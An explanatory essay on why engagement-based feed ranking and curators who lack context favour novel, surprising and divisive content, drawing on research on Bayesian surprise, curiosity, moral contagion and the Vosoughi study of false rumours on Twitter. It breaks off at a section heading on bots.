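# Why novel and controversial content wins engagement, and why curators who lack context select it too

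## What a feed ranks, and what its curators can see

Much of the news, opinion and science that people see has been selected for them. An editor picks the stories for a front page, forum members vote posts up and down, and on the large social media platforms a program sorts the posts each time a user opens the app. Novel and controversial items tend to do well in these selections, sometimes better than the people in charge intended. Explanations focus on what the selector measures and how much context it has about the subject.

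A *curator* is any person, crowd or program that chooses which items others will see, such as a magazine editor, the voters on Reddit or the software behind Instagram's feed. *Context* is what a curator knows beyond the item itself, such as earlier work, the reliability of the source and what is normal in the field. When an article reports that a pill halves heart attacks, a cardiologist may remember three failed trials of the same compound, but a general reader won't. *Drift* is an unintended shift in a curator's selections towards novel or divisive items. An editor who set out to cover the city budget has drifted if, a year later, half the stories are about feuds on the council.

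Platforms judge interest in a post mostly by what users do, and rarely ask what they thought of it. An *engagement signal* is a recorded action, such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent, that a platform takes as a sign of interest. Someone who stops scrolling for forty seconds over a photograph of a car crash has sent one, whether or not they meant to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes engagement from *retention*, which is whether people keep coming back to the platform. Retention is closer to what a company wants, but a platform can learn very little from it about any single post. Engagement is convenient to rank by because platforms can record it for each post within seconds.

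### From a pile of posts to an ordered feed

*Engagement-based ranking* orders items by the actions users are predicted to take on them. Platforms differ in the details but follow much the same sequence of steps.

The system first collects candidate posts. X, formerly Twitter, gathers about 1,700 for one visit to the main feed, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traces the code that the company published in 2025. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has responded to before. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that the platform considers unsafe.

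For each remaining candidate, a statistical model then estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions. X's default model makes 15 such predictions per post. Meta says the Facebook feed uses more than 100 prediction models, which cover events as specific as how many more comments a post will get if the user comments on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* summarizes the reasoning behind such predictions as asking how people like this user responded to posts like this one.

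The system now has a list of probabilities for every post and needs a single number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

**score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)**

*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, gives this same sum for Instagram's feed, though the version in use also multiplies some groups of terms together. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. The platform then makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, and inserts advertisements.

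Finally, the system records what the user did with the posts it showed and uses those records to make its next predictions. The weights can also change. Instagram's engineers set theirs with an automated search over live experiments, which looks for the combination that most improves a few company-wide measures. This process doesn't require anyone to judge how valuable a reply is to the person who receives it.

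A small example with invented numbers shows how much the weights affect the ranking. Post A is a pleasant holiday photograph, with a 10% chance of a like from a given user and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B is a complaint about cyclists, with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, both weights 1 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
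| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

With both weights at 1, A wins by 0.11 to 0.09. Raising only the reply weight, to ten times the like weight, makes B win by 0.54 to 0.20. B takes the lead once the reply weight passes 1.5, and real settings have gone well beyond ten. Bekavac and Mayer cite documentation from 2023 in which a reply was worth 27 likes. The probabilities in this example are higher than typical ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms.

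The formula doesn't account for what a reply contains, so "Lovely photo" and "people like you are the problem" each count as one reply. If complaints about cyclists reliably draw furious answers, the model will come to correctly predict that such complaints get replies, and a high reply weight will rank them higher.

Real feeds correct for some of this. X (2026) lists blocks, mutes and reports among the actions it predicts and gives them negative weights. Suppose there is a 2% chance that B makes this user block its author, no chance that A does, and a block has a weight of −20. B's score falls from 0.54 to 0.14, and A ranks first again. Meta also predicts whether a user will hide a post, demotes posts that its models classify as problematic, and surveys some users on whether a post was worth their time. Real feeds therefore use more information about what users dislike than the simple formula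 does. But these corrections work only on reactions the platform can detect, and many people who dislike a quarrel scroll past it or join in without blocking or reporting anyone.

The software also gets context only piecemeal. Facebook's signals include whether independent fact-checkers have rated a post false, which is outside knowledge, but most of the other signals record users' behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute illustrates the result with advertisements that show earwax and toenail fungus. Click rates on advertisements are so low that the system counts a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and it doesn't count the disgust of the other 999.

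### More than under which rule?

*Amplification* is the extra exposure an item or type of content gets under one ranking rule compared with a stated baseline. If celebrity feuds fill 8 of every 100 places under the baseline and 12 under the rule being studied, that rule amplifies them by 50%. Most studies use a *reverse-chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts first, as the baseline.

A feed of the latest posts from the accounts a user follows is a useful baseline because it already reflects the user's decisions about whom to follow, so anything extra in the ranked feed comes from the ranking. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out that this comparison does not show whether a ranked feed with more emotional posts exploits a weakness or gives people what they would have picked themselves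 if they could choose post by post.

The comparison also tests the whole ranking system as deployed, including any corrective measures. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the share of material from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the ranked feeds in that experiment used quality measures alongside engagement predictions. The result is good evidence that those feeds as a whole held back untrustworthy sources, but we can't tell from it what engagement prediction would do on its own.

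### What people do and what they say they want

Engagement-based ranking relies on the economic idea of *revealed preference*, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. On this reading, someone who watches an entire video of a street fight has shown that they like watching such videos. A *stated preference* is what the person says they want when asked, and the same viewer may well say they would rather not see street fights.

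Economists have often trusted what people do over what they say. Answers can fail to predict later behaviour, and respondents may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. But behaviour can mislead too. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, but the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

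Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next item automatically. The reflective side decides whether to stay only when an item lacks that appeal. Suppose a user has had enough and gains nothing from further items. If half of all items appeal to the impulsive side, this user will sit through one more item on average before leaving. If nine in ten do, the average is nine more. The platform sees a longer session in the second case and may conclude that the user is happier. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only what is good for its users, so the mistake doesn't come from greed. With some content, users do benefit from staying longer, but the platform can't tell from session length alone whether it is serving that kind.

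Platforms run some surveys to remedy this, but few users answer them, so platforms have to predict what everyone else would have said. One company at the workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. This is a weak signal, and platforms have far more data on clicks.

People say fairly consistent things about platforms in general, at least in the United States. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* surveyed 511 Americans, who believed that outrage and divisive posts spread widely and said that they should not. They wanted accurate, nuanced and educational material to spread instead. These are stated preferences about what everybody should see, and it is easier to be high-minded about that than about what to view oneself.

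### New, surprising, controversial, divisive

*Novelty* is how much an item differs from what its audience has already seen. *Surprise* is how much an item changes what a particular person believes, which depends on their earlier beliefs. Everyday speech and much research conflate the two, as Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) complain in *Novelty or Surprise?*. They tie novelty to memory and surprise to expectation. Snow in July surprises a town that sees snow every winter, though snow is nothing new there. Tonight's winning lottery numbers are very probably a combination nobody has seen before, but they surprise no one. Novelty and surprise also seem to affect people differently. In the experiment reported in *Novelty is not surprise*, people used surprise to adjust how fast they learned when their surroundings changed, while novelty drew them to explore.

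*Controversial content* is content on which people disagree strongly. *The echo chamber effect on social media* takes gun control, vaccination and abortion as its examples. *Divisive content* is controversial content that sets groups against each other, usually by attacking an opposing group. A post that lays out the arguments for and against a gun law is controversial, and one that calls the law's supporters traitors is also divisive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* separates constructive conflict, which can be part of important social change, from destructive conflict, in which positions harden around identity. A count of replies doesn't show which kind of conflict a post has started, and it may even favour the destructive kind. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and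 van der Linden, 2021) found that mention of political opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did.

### Two routes to drift

A curator who follows audience numbers can drift toward content they weren't looking for, even when the numbers are accurate. The ranking program is built to follow these numbers, and an editor with a live chart of clicks on the wall can do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts close to the limit of what the company allowed drew more engagement on average, even from people who said afterwards that they disliked the posts.

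How far this goes depends on which metric the curator follows, and for how long. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than the comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse test, removing quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues describe both cases and note that the experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks. A team on that schedule would have seen the initial drop in viewing after YouTube's change but missed the later gain.

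The other route doesn't require an audience. A curator who can't judge quality may choose by what interests them instead. Someone with no training in immunology who has to pick the best of twenty immunology papers can't assess the methods, so they may pick the ones with the most gripping summaries. The distinction between novelty and surprise suggests why this might tilt the choice toward what seems new. If people judge novelty against memory, a curator who knows little about a field will find more of it new, including results that specialists have known for decades.

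Surprise requires an expectation, and a newcomer to immunology has few expectations about it, so a measurement that astonishes an expert may mean nothing to them. But the newcomer does hold common beliefs, such as that sugar makes children hyperactive, and a paper that contradicts one of these will stand out from the others. So a lack of context probably changes which papers seem surprising, favouring those that contradict common beliefs, rather than making every paper more surprising.

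The two routes need different remedies. Hiding the click counts or changing the weights should help a curator who follows the audience, but it wouldn't help one who is intrigued by the wrong papers and needs context, or a colleague who has it. The eight cases test both routes. The studies of Facebook, X and Bluesky mostly concern audience numbers, while the journalists, TEDx volunteers and language models had to rely more on their own judgement of unfamiliar material. Reddit users who vote on a link without opening it could be relying on either the numbers or their own judgement.

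## Why surprising and disputed content holds attention

Drift through audience numbers and drift through a curator's own judgement both depend on ordinary human interest. Psychologists have studied this interest by tracking where people look and counting what they click, share and reply to. The results vary considerably depending on which of these they measure.

### Surprise as a change of belief

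Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, turn the idea of surprise as a change of belief into a formula. A person starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis they are considering. The observation changes these probabilities, by Bayes' theorem, into a *posterior*. Surprise is the distance between the two, and Itti and Baldi calculate it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

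**surprise = sum over hypotheses of posterior × log₂(posterior ÷ prior)**

The unit of surprise is the bit, which Itti and Baldi suggest calling a "wow". If an observation changes no beliefs, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and there is no surprise.

Two invented papers study a soil fungus. One reports that the fungus helps pine seedlings absorb phosphorus, which specialists already think 90% likely. The other reports that it protects the seedlings from frost, which specialists think only 10% likely. A novice knows nothing about either claim and gives both 50%. Each paper contains evidence that is nine times as likely to turn up if its claim is true as if it is false. This evidence multiplies the odds by nine, so the novice's odds on each claim go from even to 9 to 1, or 90%. The novice's surprise for each paper is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

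| Reader and claim | Belief before | Belief after | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, either claim | 50% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Specialist, phosphorus | 90% | 98.8% | 0.10 bits |
| Specialist, frost | 10% | 50% | 0.74 bits |

The novice finds the routine paper about five times as surprising as the specialist does, but finds the frost paper less surprising than the specialist does. It takes some knowledge of fungi to see how odd the frost paper's claim is. The two papers surprise the novice equally, so a novice who chooses by surprise is picking between them at random.

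A specialist who chose by surprise alone would pick the frost paper every time and do worse than a coin toss. Knowing how much to believe the paper helps the specialist. After reading the same evidence, the specialist gives the frost claim even odds, while the novice is 90% sure of it. Context can also change how much the evidence counts. If the specialist knows that this laboratory's results seldom hold up, and so treats the frost result as only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the surprise falls to about 0.01 bits.

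*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) compares several other definitions, including *Shannon surprise*, which depends on how improbable an observation was, and notes that Bayesian surprise can't be calculated from Shannon surprise alone. An observation may be equally improbable under every hypothesis a person holds, so it gives them no reason to prefer one. Itti and Baldi's example is a shower of randomly coloured pixels, which, like winning lottery numbers, is always new but soon stops being surprising.

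To test whether surprise draws the eye, Itti and Baldi recorded where eight people looked as they watched video clips. The 50 clips totalled just over 25 minutes and included street scenes, video games, sports and commercials. Four people watched each clip, and the eight viewers made 10,192 saccades, or quick jumps of the gaze, in total. A program calculated how surprising each part of the picture was, using simple features such as colour and motion.

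About 72% of the saccades landed on places with more surprise than average. The figure rose to 84% where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot. Surprise predicted the viewers' gaze nearly 20% better than the next best of the six measures, which was based on how much a place stands out from its surroundings. The two measures differ for something like a constantly blinking light, which continues to stand out but is surprising only for a moment.

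This is strong evidence about glances. But the program modelled beliefs about patches of colour and movement, and did not model what viewers thought was happening in the clip. Claiming that surprising articles draw readers in the same way extends the theory well past what this experiment tested.

### A sensible habit in an unusual setting

A taste for surprise is often useful. By Itti and Baldi's formula, reading only what leaves one's beliefs unchanged yields no surprise, and a person learns more from something that changes their mind. But an observation can be too far from what someone knows to be of any use to them. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, found that rhesus monkeys attend most to moderately surprising events, as people do, including infants. The monkeys had no task and got no reward for looking,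 so the preference seems to be spontaneous.

Paying attention to surprises works best when nobody has arranged them. A crash in the kitchen is worth investigating because nobody staged it to get attention. People who write posts are competing for attention, and surprising readers is easier if the post doesn't have to be right. Surprising claims can mislead even when everyone is honest. In the fungus example, the two papers had equally strong evidence, but the more surprising claim was still far more likely to be false.

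A feed also makes it harder to get used to things. A blinking light stops being surprising because it is the same light each time, but a feed shows a different item each time, so a user can tire of one miracle cure and still be surprised by the next.

### Curiosity about the half-known

People have to decide whether to click on an item before its content can surprise them. In *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), the economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap is uncomfortable, so they look for information that would close it.

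On this account, people need some knowledge before they can be curious. Loewenstein illustrates this with the capitals of the 50 American states. Someone who knows three capitals thinks of themselves as knowing three, while someone who knows 47 thinks of themselves as missing three and is more likely to want to learn them.

Laboratory studies partly support this. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, describe research in which people answered trivia questions and rated how curious they were about the correct answers. Curiosity was highest when people's confidence in their own answer was between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower when they were nearly sure or had hardly any idea.

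Itti and Baldi's formula gives the same peak for a yes-or-no question. Someone who thinks both answers are equally likely will get one bit of surprise from learning which is right. Someone who is 90% sure will get 0.47 bits on average, because they will usually be right. Curiosity in such a case looks like a reasonable forecast of how much there is to learn.

Publishers have tried to create information gaps with headlines that hold back the main fact of the story. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine experiments on such headlines. Three found that the headlines significantly reduced people's interest, two found that they increased it, and four found no clear effect. The two researchers suspected that both too little and too much information put readers off, so the effect of a vaguer headline would depend on how vague the alternatives were.

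They tested this on 8,977 experiments in which a US publisher had shown different headlines for the same story to different visitors. They scored each headline for concreteness by averaging ratings of its words, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. Greater concreteness went with more clicks among vague headlines, but with fewer among headlines that were already concrete. The scores are rough, correlating at 0.61 with people's own ratings of the headlines, and nobody knows what the visitors already knew about the stories. But the result explains why earlier experiments could find opposite effects, and it suggests that following clicks won't push an editor towards ever vaguer headlines.

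The information gap also limits what a curator without context is likely to pick. A general reader probably doesn't know enough about T-cell receptor signalling to feel that anything is missing, so curators who lack context may neglect whole subjects, as well as choose poorly within the ones they have heard of.

### Interesting if true

People sometimes share things they don't quite believe. Altay, de Araujo and Mercier (2022), in *If This Account Is True, It Is Most Enormously Wonderful*, proposed that people do this when an item has high *interestingness-if-true*, meaning that it would be very interesting if it were true. In three experiments, a total of 904 participants saw a mix of true and fake news stories and rated how accurate each story was, how interesting it would be if true, and how willing they would be to share it.

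Participants judged the fake stories less accurate than the true ones, but more interesting if true. Both ratings predicted willingness to share, and on balance participants were more willing to share the true stories.

Sharing a story that is probably false can be reasonable, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a friend would value a story at 10 if it were true and at nothing if it were false, and it has a 20% chance of being true. Its expected value is 2. A story that would be worth 2 if true, and has a 90% chance of being true, has an expected value of 1.8. Passing on the doubtful story is therefore defensible, particularly with a "not sure about this, but". Some stories, such as one promoting a bogus cancer treatment, would do harm if false, which lowers their expected value. When a platform counts shares, it records a doubtful share the same way as one the sender was certain of, so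 the doubt is lost.

A story that is only surprising seems to attract less engagement than one that is also alarming. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* (2026) compared teenagers' intentions to share news with the emotions they reported. Intentions were 0.45 points higher when they reported surprise or sadness than when they reported a neutral response, 0.77 points higher for anger and 0.87 points higher for fear. Because the emotions were the teenagers' own reactions to the stories, the frightening stories may have differed from the others in further ways.

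Emotion may matter less with pictures. Steimer (2025), in *New research suggests memorable images are more likely to go viral online*, reports that researchers in Wilma Bainbridge's laboratory at the University of Chicago argue that memorability influences how far an image spreads more than emotion does. For example, people are more likely to remember an image of a watermelon carved to look like a reptile's head than a photograph of a beautiful beach.

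### Controversy and conversation

In *When, Why, and How Controversy Causes Conversation*, Chen and Berger (2013) found that comments increased with a topic's controversy up to a point, then decreased. The 48 people they asked had expected discussion to keep increasing with controversy.

Chen and Berger collected all 208 articles that appeared over two days in January 2011 in six sections of Topix, a news site where readers could comment anonymously. New stories went to the top of the page, so editors weren't giving the controversial ones better positions. Two raters scored each article for controversy from 1 to 7, and Chen and Berger counted the 4,741 comments that arrived over the next 15 days. The number of comments rose with controversy up to a score of 4.6, then fell.

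The curve that Chen and Berger fitted is an inverted U, but it does not fall back to its starting level. An article with the maximum controversy score of 7 still gets roughly twice as many comments as an article with a score of 1. A program that ranked these articles by comments would have put the moderately controversial ones first, but it would still have ranked the most controversial above the blandest.

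The reversal was sharper in an experiment with 63 people. Chen and Berger asked each person to imagine an anonymous online chat with strangers and rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to discuss one aspect of women's rights. The average rating was 3.05 for the right to own property, 5.25 for equal pay and 3.36 for abortion.

Chen and Berger propose that controversy makes a topic more interesting but also more uncomfortable to discuss, and that at some point the discomfort grows faster than the interest. If the discomfort comes from worry about what other people will think, it should matter more when those people know who is speaking. Chen and Berger tested this with 146 participants, who came up with their own topics of low, moderate and high controversy. Some imagined chatting under untraceable nicknames and others under their real names.

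| Likelihood of joining in (1 to 7) | Low controversy | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a nickname | 4.24 | 5.61 | 4.04 |
| Under a real name | 4.87 | 4.24 | 3.58 |

Participants were again most willing to discuss moderately controversial topics when they used nicknames. This peak disappeared when they used their real names, and they were less willing to discuss a highly controversial topic than a bland one. Their ratings of their own interest and discomfort also fit the explanation, and discomfort mattered more when names were visible.

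More recent work on sharing also suggests that people are wary of disagreement. In *Perceived community alignment increases information sharing* (2025), participants read summaries of news articles and said how likely they would be to share each one and how confident they were that their friends on social media would see it as they did. They were more willing to share when they expected agreement.

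Platforms are nonetheless full of political quarrels, perhaps partly because the people who post differ from the average person in these studies. *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel's review of research on what spreads, cites an estimate that about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation there. It also cites a finding that the few people who often interact with politicians on Twitter approve of divisive posts, while most people don't. If discomfort keeps most people from replying, the platform records replies only from the rest.

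A topic can also divide the country without dividing a person's friends. Attacking the other party in a post to followers who all vote the same way is divisive, but it carries very little risk of an awkward conversation.

### Moral language and political opponents

In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted *moral-emotional* words, which express both a feeling and a moral judgement. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, an effect they called *moral contagion*.

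Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced that result from the original data and then tried the method on six other collections of tweets. In their first analysis, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six, one about COVID-19 and one about the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. For those two, they could also control for features such as the tweeter's number of followers. With these controls, the link held for the Mueller tweets but did not hold for the COVID-19 tweets.

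They also tested a deliberately implausible theory, that tweets containing more of the letters X, Y and Z are shared more. A higher letter count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five of the six, the letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did. The reason may be mundane, for instance that longer tweets contain more of every letter. In collections this large and messy, many features of a tweet will correlate with retweets, so a correlation alone doesn't show that people shared a tweet because of its moral language.

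Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) defended moral contagion with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They repeated the original study on 849,266 messages, using an analysis registered in advance, and found that each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12%, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 19%. The effect is smaller than first reported, but it isn't an artifact of the three topics in the original study.

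Pooling many correlations can't establish what causes them, so experiments are more useful for that. In *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, Brady and Van Bavel (2025) report experimental evidence that moral-emotional language affects people's intentions to share. They also found that people saw partisans who shared such messages as more committed to their own side, but as less open-minded and less worthwhile for the other side to talk to. Someone who mainly wants their own party's approval may gladly accept that trade-off.

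A different reanalysis points to much larger effects. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead of a word list to identify moral content in nine collections of tweets from both sides of the dispute. The model's labels predicted more retweets in seven of the nine. For gun control, the word list had shown no effect, but tweets the model labelled as moral got 3.73 times as many retweets.

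The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the language model matched human judgements of whether a tweet was moral 72% of the time, and the two main word lists matched them 68% and 70% of the time. That small gain in accuracy doesn't obviously explain the large jump in the effect. The units may also differ, since adding one moral word is a smaller change than going from no moral content to some.

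The effect also varies with the subject and the speaker. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) found that moral-emotional language on Chinese social media spread widely when people blamed an individual. The effect weakened and sometimes reversed when the issue was how institutions govern. Ordinary users gained more from emotional language than verified and institutional accounts did.

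Rathje and colleagues found a stronger link between sharing and mentions of political opponents in 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the other side was associated with about 67% more shares on average, compared with 5% to 17% more for each moral-emotional word. This evidence is also correlational, but the link was positive in all eight of their datasets and much larger than any that Burton and colleagues found for the letters X, Y and Z, where the highest figure was 13% per letter.

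Hostility may not explain all of this engagement. Rathje and colleagues counted names and labels, so when a liberal outlet posted that President Trump had been impeached, "Trump" counted as a word about the other side. That post got 82,886 shares, but it was also very big news. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) classified 62,118 Facebook posts by politicians, commentators and partisan media from a few weeks in July 2024, when Donald Trump was shot at and Joe Biden left the presidential race. After these events, posts expressing solidarity with one's own side also drew engagement. Hostility may still be the most dependable way to get shares in an ordinary week.

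Outside politics, the pattern can reverse. Rathje and Van Bavel list studies in which positive *New York Times* articles, advertisements, science findings and tweets about archaeology were more likely to be shared. Much of the best-known research on what spreads deals with American politics, so its findings may not apply to a curator of gardening videos.

### A different winner for each action

Which posts a platform promotes depends heavily on the action it counts. In Rathje and colleagues' study of Facebook posts by news outlets, each word about the other side was associated with 3.3 times as many "angry" reactions for liberal outlets and 1.8 times as many for conservative ones. Each word about the outlet's own side was associated with more "love" reactions, 1.7 times as many for liberal outlets and 2.3 times as many for conservative ones. Words about opponents also predicted more comments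 and "haha" reactions. Ranking the same posts by "love" reactions would therefore have favoured posts about the outlet's own side, while ranking them by comments would have favoured posts about opponents.

What people read also differs from what they share. Rathje and Van Bavel cite evidence that people pay attention to a more politically varied set of information than they share, and that positive content does better in public sharing than in private viewing, perhaps because people like to be seen as cheerful.

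*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026) recorded three responses to the same news items. Participants first judged whether an item was accurate. They were willing to share 11% of the true items and 7% of the false ones, but truth made no significant difference to whether they wanted to read more. After learning which items were false, they clicked through to 9% of the true items and 7% of the false ones. Asking about accuracy first probably made people more careful than they would be on a real feed. Even so, their doubts affected their willingness to share and had no clear effect on their curiosity, as one would expect if curiosity depends on what an item would mean if it were true.

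Total likes can be a misleading measure of approval. Rathje and Van Bavel describe a study in which hostile tweets received more likes than other tweets, but fewer likes per retweet. The hostile tweets had reached more people, and a smaller share of those people seem to have liked them. Human judges who rated the tweets tended to disapprove of those with few likes per retweet. A platform that looked only at total likes would conclude that hostile tweets are popular, although their likes per retweet suggest the opposite.

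Replies can also produce more replies. In *Anger breeds controversy*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) found that controversial comments on Reddit express more anger and less joy and admiration than other comments, and that the comments that follow them also become angrier. If angry people reply more, some of the replies under a post respond to the argument and have little to do with the original post, but a program that counts replies will credit the post with all of them.

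## Rumours on Twitter and the novelty explanation

One study of Twitter did much to popularise the idea that falsehood spreads because it is new. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) reported that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and that they were also more novel. Engber (2022), who admitted in *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study* to having shared a false story about the study, reported that about 5,000 academic papers had cited it and more than 500 news outlets had mentioned it.

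Twitter's users are the curators here. They pass tweets on to their followers by retweeting them, often before anyone has checked whether they are true. According to the MIT News article *Study: On Twitter, false news travels faster than true stories*, Vosoughi followed the aftermath of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing on Twitter and realised that much of what he read there was rumour. Twitter supported the research that followed and gave the team access to its full archive. Roy was the company's chief media scientist from 2013 to 2017.

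### From fact-checks to cascades

Vosoughi and colleagues began with the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact. They searched Twitter's archive for replies that linked to a verdict, took the tweet each reply was answering, and checked that the tweet and the verdict concerned the same claim. Then they looked for other tweets with the same text, picture or link, and collected all the retweets. This gave them 2,448 rumours, of which 1,699 were false, 490 true and 259 a mixture. About 3 million people had tweeted them more than 4.5 million times. The search went back to 2006, but the rumours it found date from 2008 to December 2016.

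A *cascade* is an unbroken chain of retweets that leads back to one original tweet. If ten people independently tweet the same rumour and nobody retweets them, the rumour has ten cascades of one person each. The 2,448 rumours had about 126,000 cascades between them.

Suppose someone tweets that a shark is swimming down a flooded street. Two people retweet it, four more retweet it from those two, and one person retweets it from one of the four. The *size* of this cascade is eight, the number of people who tweeted or retweeted. Its *depth* is three, the number of steps from the original tweet to the most distant retweet. Its *breadth* is four, the largest number of people at any one step.

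Measuring a cascade's depth and breadth, though not its size, involves some guesswork, because Twitter credits every retweet to the original author. The researchers used follower lists and timing to infer who had retweeted whom. If a user didn't follow the original author but did follow an earlier retweeter, they assumed that the user had seen the rumour through that retweeter. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), errors in such reconstructions become more likely as cascades grow.

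The largest false cascade involved 46,895 people and the largest true one 1,649. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to involve 1,500 people, and false political stories spread fastest. But few cascades grew this large, and only 39% of false ones and 25% of true ones got even one retweet.

The people who spread false rumours had fewer followers, were less active and had joined Twitter more recently than those who spread true ones, so well-connected accounts can't explain the gap. To allow for such differences, the researchers modelled 3.7 million opportunities to retweet a rumour. The 70% figure comes from this model, which compares false rumours with true and mixed ones combined. It is an increase in the odds of a retweet rather than the probability. If 1% of people who saw a true rumour retweeted it, odds 1.7 times as high would mean 1.7% for a false one. If half retweeted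 the true rumour, 63% would retweet the false one, an increase of only about a quarter. Most people scroll past most tweets, so the usual reading of "70% more likely" is probably close enough.

### How the researchers measured novelty

Vosoughi and colleagues studied 4,769 users, of whom 3,870 had retweeted a false rumour and 899 a true one. For each user, they sampled tweets from the 60 days before the retweet, posted by accounts the user followed. The sample contained 24,577 tweets, about five per user, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones each user had read.

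To compare the rumours with these earlier tweets, they used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They trained it on 10 million tweets and had it find 200 topics. The model describes each tweet as a mixture of topics, and a rumour counts as novel if its mixture is far from that of the user's earlier tweets. The simplest of their three measures is:

**novelty = 1 − cosine similarity of the two mixtures**

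Cosine similarity is 1 when the mixtures are identical and 0 when they have no topic in common. Suppose there are only three topics, and a user's earlier tweets are 70% football, 20% cooking and 10% politics. A rumour about a player's transfer that is 80% football, 10% cooking and 10% politics has a novelty of 0.01. A rumour about a senator that is 80% politics, 10% football and 10% cooking has a novelty of 0.72.

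One of the other two measures uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Itti and Baldi's formula for surprise does, but it compares topics rather than beliefs. False rumours were more novel than true ones on all three measures.

The researchers measured whether a subject was unusual for the user, not whether the claim was surprising. In the football example, a false report that the club's star striker has died would astonish the user but score close to zero because it is about football, while stale political gossip would score high.

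Users might not have perceived the rumours as novel, so the researchers also examined replies. They matched the words in each reply to a dictionary that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions, and calculated each emotion's share. Replies to false rumours expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The difference was largest for surprise.

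This is indirect evidence about why people retweet, since the people who reply may not be the ones who share. Some of the emotion may also come from people who recognised the rumour as false. A reply such as "Disgusting that anyone believes this" counts as disgust, and replies to false rumours contained 13% more words of disagreement than replies to true ones.

### From novel rumours to a preference for novelty

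Vosoughi and colleagues wrote that they could not claim novelty causes retweets, but they did conclude that people are more likely to retweet novel information. Their measurements don't establish even this, because they scored novelty only for rumours that users had retweeted and could not compare these with rumours the same users had seen and ignored.

The study found that false rumours were more novel than true ones and got more retweets. Novelty may explain the extra retweets, but so may some other difference between false and true rumours. Separating these explanations would require comparing more and less novel rumours among the false ones, or changing how novel a rumour is while keeping everything else about it the same.

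The users who retweeted false rumours may also have followed different accounts from those who retweeted true ones. If people who share true political stories tend to follow many political accounts, those stories will be close to what they usually see and will get low novelty scores. Part of the difference in novelty would then come from the audiences. To support the idea that novelty attracts attention, the paper cites Itti and Baldi's study, in which eight people watched video clips.

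### Taking out the bots

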